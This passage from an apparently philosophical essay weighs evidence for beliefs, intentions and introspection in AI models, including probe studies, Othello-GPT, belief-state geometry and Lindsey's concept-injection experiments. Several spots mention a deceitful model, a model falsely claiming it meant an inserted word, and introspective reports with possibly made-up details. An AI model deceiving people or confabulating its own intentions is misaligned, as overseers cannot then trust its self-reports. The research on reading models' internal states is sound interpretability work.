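- Coherence: the readings fit together when someone rephrases, negates or combines sentences.
- Uniformity: the same way of reading it works for different subjects.
- Use: the model relies on it to produce its output, in the way that one relies on a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested probes that another team trained to detect whether a model represents a sentence as true. The probes were over 80% accurate on sentences stating common facts, such as "Paris is the capital of France". When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even after some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something that correlated with truth in the original sentences but was not truth.

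Coherence alone is no safer as a test of belief, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent. It is hard to test whether a model uses a belief, because what someone does with a belief depends on what they want. For example, an honest model and a deceitful one would both benefit from having accurate information, but they would give different answers.

*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) covers desires and intentions as well as beliefs. Philosophers call these propositional attitudes because each is an attitude towards a proposition, such as that it is raining. Chalmers proposed that researchers try to build a "thought logger", a program that would list a network's main attitudes as it runs. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement that a certain queen move has an 80% chance of winning, then the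 goal of making that move.

Existing methods fall well short of this. In 2024, Anthropic broke the activations of one of its Claude models into millions of simpler features. One became active at mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and amplifying it made the model talk about the bridge constantly. But Chalmers pointed out that finding an active concept does not reveal what the network represents about it. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the proposition could be "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even if researchers knew the whole proposition, they would still need to know whether it was a goal, a belief or only a supposition.

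The probe that reads which discs in Othello-GPT are "mine" is a good test for both proposals. It easily meets the accuracy condition, at 99.6%. Some coherence is built in, because the probe has to divide a total probability of 1 among mine, yours and empty. None of the experiments tested whether the network represents combinations, such as one square being mine or another being empty. Uniformity is also limited, because each square needs its own direction, even though the same method works for every square, and the network deals only with Othello. The interventions are good evidence of use, although the endgame results suggest that the network doesn't always need its representation of the board.

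Chalmers's approach is to identify which proposition the network represents and what attitude the network has to that proposition. The proposition might be that a certain square holds a disc of the player about to move. Chalmers thought that Othello-GPT in effect has attitudes that model the board, and that the interventions strengthen the case for this. The attitude is harder to establish than the proposition. A belief can serve different desires, but Othello-GPT has only one task, so an experimenter cannot give it a different aim while keeping its board fixed.

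Li and colleagues came closest to this by training another version of the network on about 112,000 championship games, whose players were trying to win. In the first version, a predicted move depended mainly on the squares that made it legal. In the championship version, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned what makes a move good. But because this is a separate network, it doesn't show the same belief serving a new goal. I think Othello-GPT has a representation of the board and uses it, but calling that representation a belief also implies that it differs from a desire or a supposition, which nobody has tested in this network. Chalmers would also accept a weaker description, since on his broader definition even a thermostat has attitudes if it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

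### Belief states in the technical sense

Researchers have also found "belief states" in transformers, the type of network that most language models use. In this technical sense, a belief state is the list of probabilities that an ideal observer, who knows a process's rule but sees only the symbols it prints, would assign to its hidden states. The hidden process with states P and Q, which prints zeros and ones, is a simple example. When it has printed n zeros since the last 1, the observer would assign probability n/(n + 1) to Q and the rest to P.

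Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol from processes of this kind. They calculated the ideal observer's belief state after each sequence, then looked for a linear rule that would recover it from the activations. For a process with three hidden states, each belief state is a point in a triangle, and the points form a fractal, which the linear rule recovered from the activations.

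The networks also kept more information than they needed to predict the next digit. Another process repeatedly generated two random binary digits and then a third, which was 1 if the first two differed and 0 if they matched. For an observer who knows where the cycle starts, the second digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first digit was. The observer's belief state still depends on the first digit, because that digit affects the third, and the activations preserved this difference.

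A network can encode a belief state in this sense without believing anything in the ordinary sense. For the process with states P and Q, a mechanical counter of the zeros since the last 1 carries the same information, though it has no desires and no concept of a hidden process. The result still supports the view that training a network to predict symbols can make it track what produces them, which is how Herrmann and Levinstein thought a representation of truth might arise.

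### Asking the model about its own states

The usual way to find out what a person believes or intends is to ask them. A language model will also answer such questions, but it has learned from a large amount of text in which people describe their own thoughts, so it could answer convincingly without any access to its internal state.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could detect a known concept added to their activations. To obtain a vector for text in capital letters, for example, Lindsey recorded a model's activations on such text and subtracted its activations on a control prompt. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added the vector to its activations, and asked what it detected. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought and linked it to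 loudness or shouting, before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, the most capable models in the study, succeeded about 20% of the time with the right injection strength and layer.

In another experiment, on intentions, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's previous reply as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the activations from before that reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its answer about what it had meant to say therefore depended on its earlier internal state. Its claim to have intended the word was false, since Lindsey had chosen it, and a full record of the activations and the injection would show this.

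Lindsey set four conditions for introspective awareness. A model's report of its internal state must be accurate, it must depend on that state, and this dependence must not run through the model's own written output. The model must also represent the fact that it is in the state, rather than just produce a word that the state makes likely. To test this last condition, Lindsey asked models whether they had an unexpected thought, instead of what the thought was, but accepted that the evidence that they meet it is only indirect. The models also added details that they may have made up, such as that a thought seemed overly intense.

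Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argued that such results do not yet establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, a report would have to draw on internal states in a way that the input alone could not explain, and come from a representation of those states, not just from ordinary processing. A one-line program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever a number gets too large could reliably detect injections without introspecting.

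In some earlier experiments by other teams, models learned from examples to predict labels that the researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues found that simple probes predicted the labels equally well from the input words, before the network had processed them. When they used labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the one model family they compared directly with the original study did little better than always giving the most common label. The earlier experiments therefore do not show that the models had any special access to their own states.

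Lindsey's experiment avoids this problem because the injected concept is not in the input. Singh and colleagues suspected that the models detect only that something is odd. They added trials that left the activations unchanged but used a prompt telling the model it was obsessed with a concept. They could not test the Claude models, so they used models with public weights. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's basic pattern of few false alarms and a fair number of detections, but both often described the obsessive prompts as injected thoughts. When Singh and colleagues offered "the text was manipulated" as a third answer, neither model could reliably tell the injection trials from the prompt trials.

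This is a serious problem for the claim that these models detect interventions on their activations as such, but it is less clear that it counts against introspection in general. A person may know what is on their mind without knowing how it got there, and Singh and colleagues allowed that a real self-monitor might also be unable to tell. Claude also sometimes named the injected concept, which requires more than a sense that something is odd. A sceptic could answer that this sense produces the "yes" and the injected vector then makes the right word more likely. To settle this, researchers would need to trace how the network produces its report. Singh and colleagues did not conclude that models lack introspection, and they expected that a model could be trained to pass their test.

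### Content and experience

Internal evidence can show that a network has states with a certain structure and uses them, but it can't by itself show that those states are about Othello. Suppose Othello-GPT's 60 tokens had come from the records of a panel of lamps that obeyed the same rules, with two colours of light instead of two colours of disc. Training would have produced an identical network with identical activations, and the same probe would have read the state of a lamp. The convention that matches each token to a square is not in the weights, and *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) includes it among the principles that connect the network to the game.

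The missing facts are easier to find for a network than for Maria. Othello-GPT's developers have its training games, so they know what its states came to track and which successes shaped them. Covariation, function and interpretation all indicate that these states are about the board, so it is reasonable to say that the network represents the positions of discs.

For larger models, Chalmers suggested adding facts about the environment when researchers know them, and otherwise replacing words like "water" with descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here". He also thought language models arguably inherit the meanings of the human words they use. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) discusses the computer scientist Andrew Ng, who argued from the Othello results that language models build models of the world and, with qualifications, understand it. The paper accepts that the network learned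 to represent the board and uses that representation to predict moves, but denies that calling it a world model establishes any broader understanding.

Evidence about experience is much harder to get. To train a probe for pain, a researcher would need some activations known to accompany pain and others known not to. We judge whether other people are in pain by what they say and their similarity to us. A language model's reports are weak evidence because it learned to talk about feelings from human text. Lindsey explicitly left the question of subjective experience open.

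Chalmers thought that a log of a system's conscious states might one day be possible, but only with a scientific theory of how physical or computational states give rise to consciousness. More interventions alone would not supply that theory, because they show only what a state causes. If two states can have the same causes and effects but feel different, as Block and Fodor suggested, every intervention would give the same result for both.
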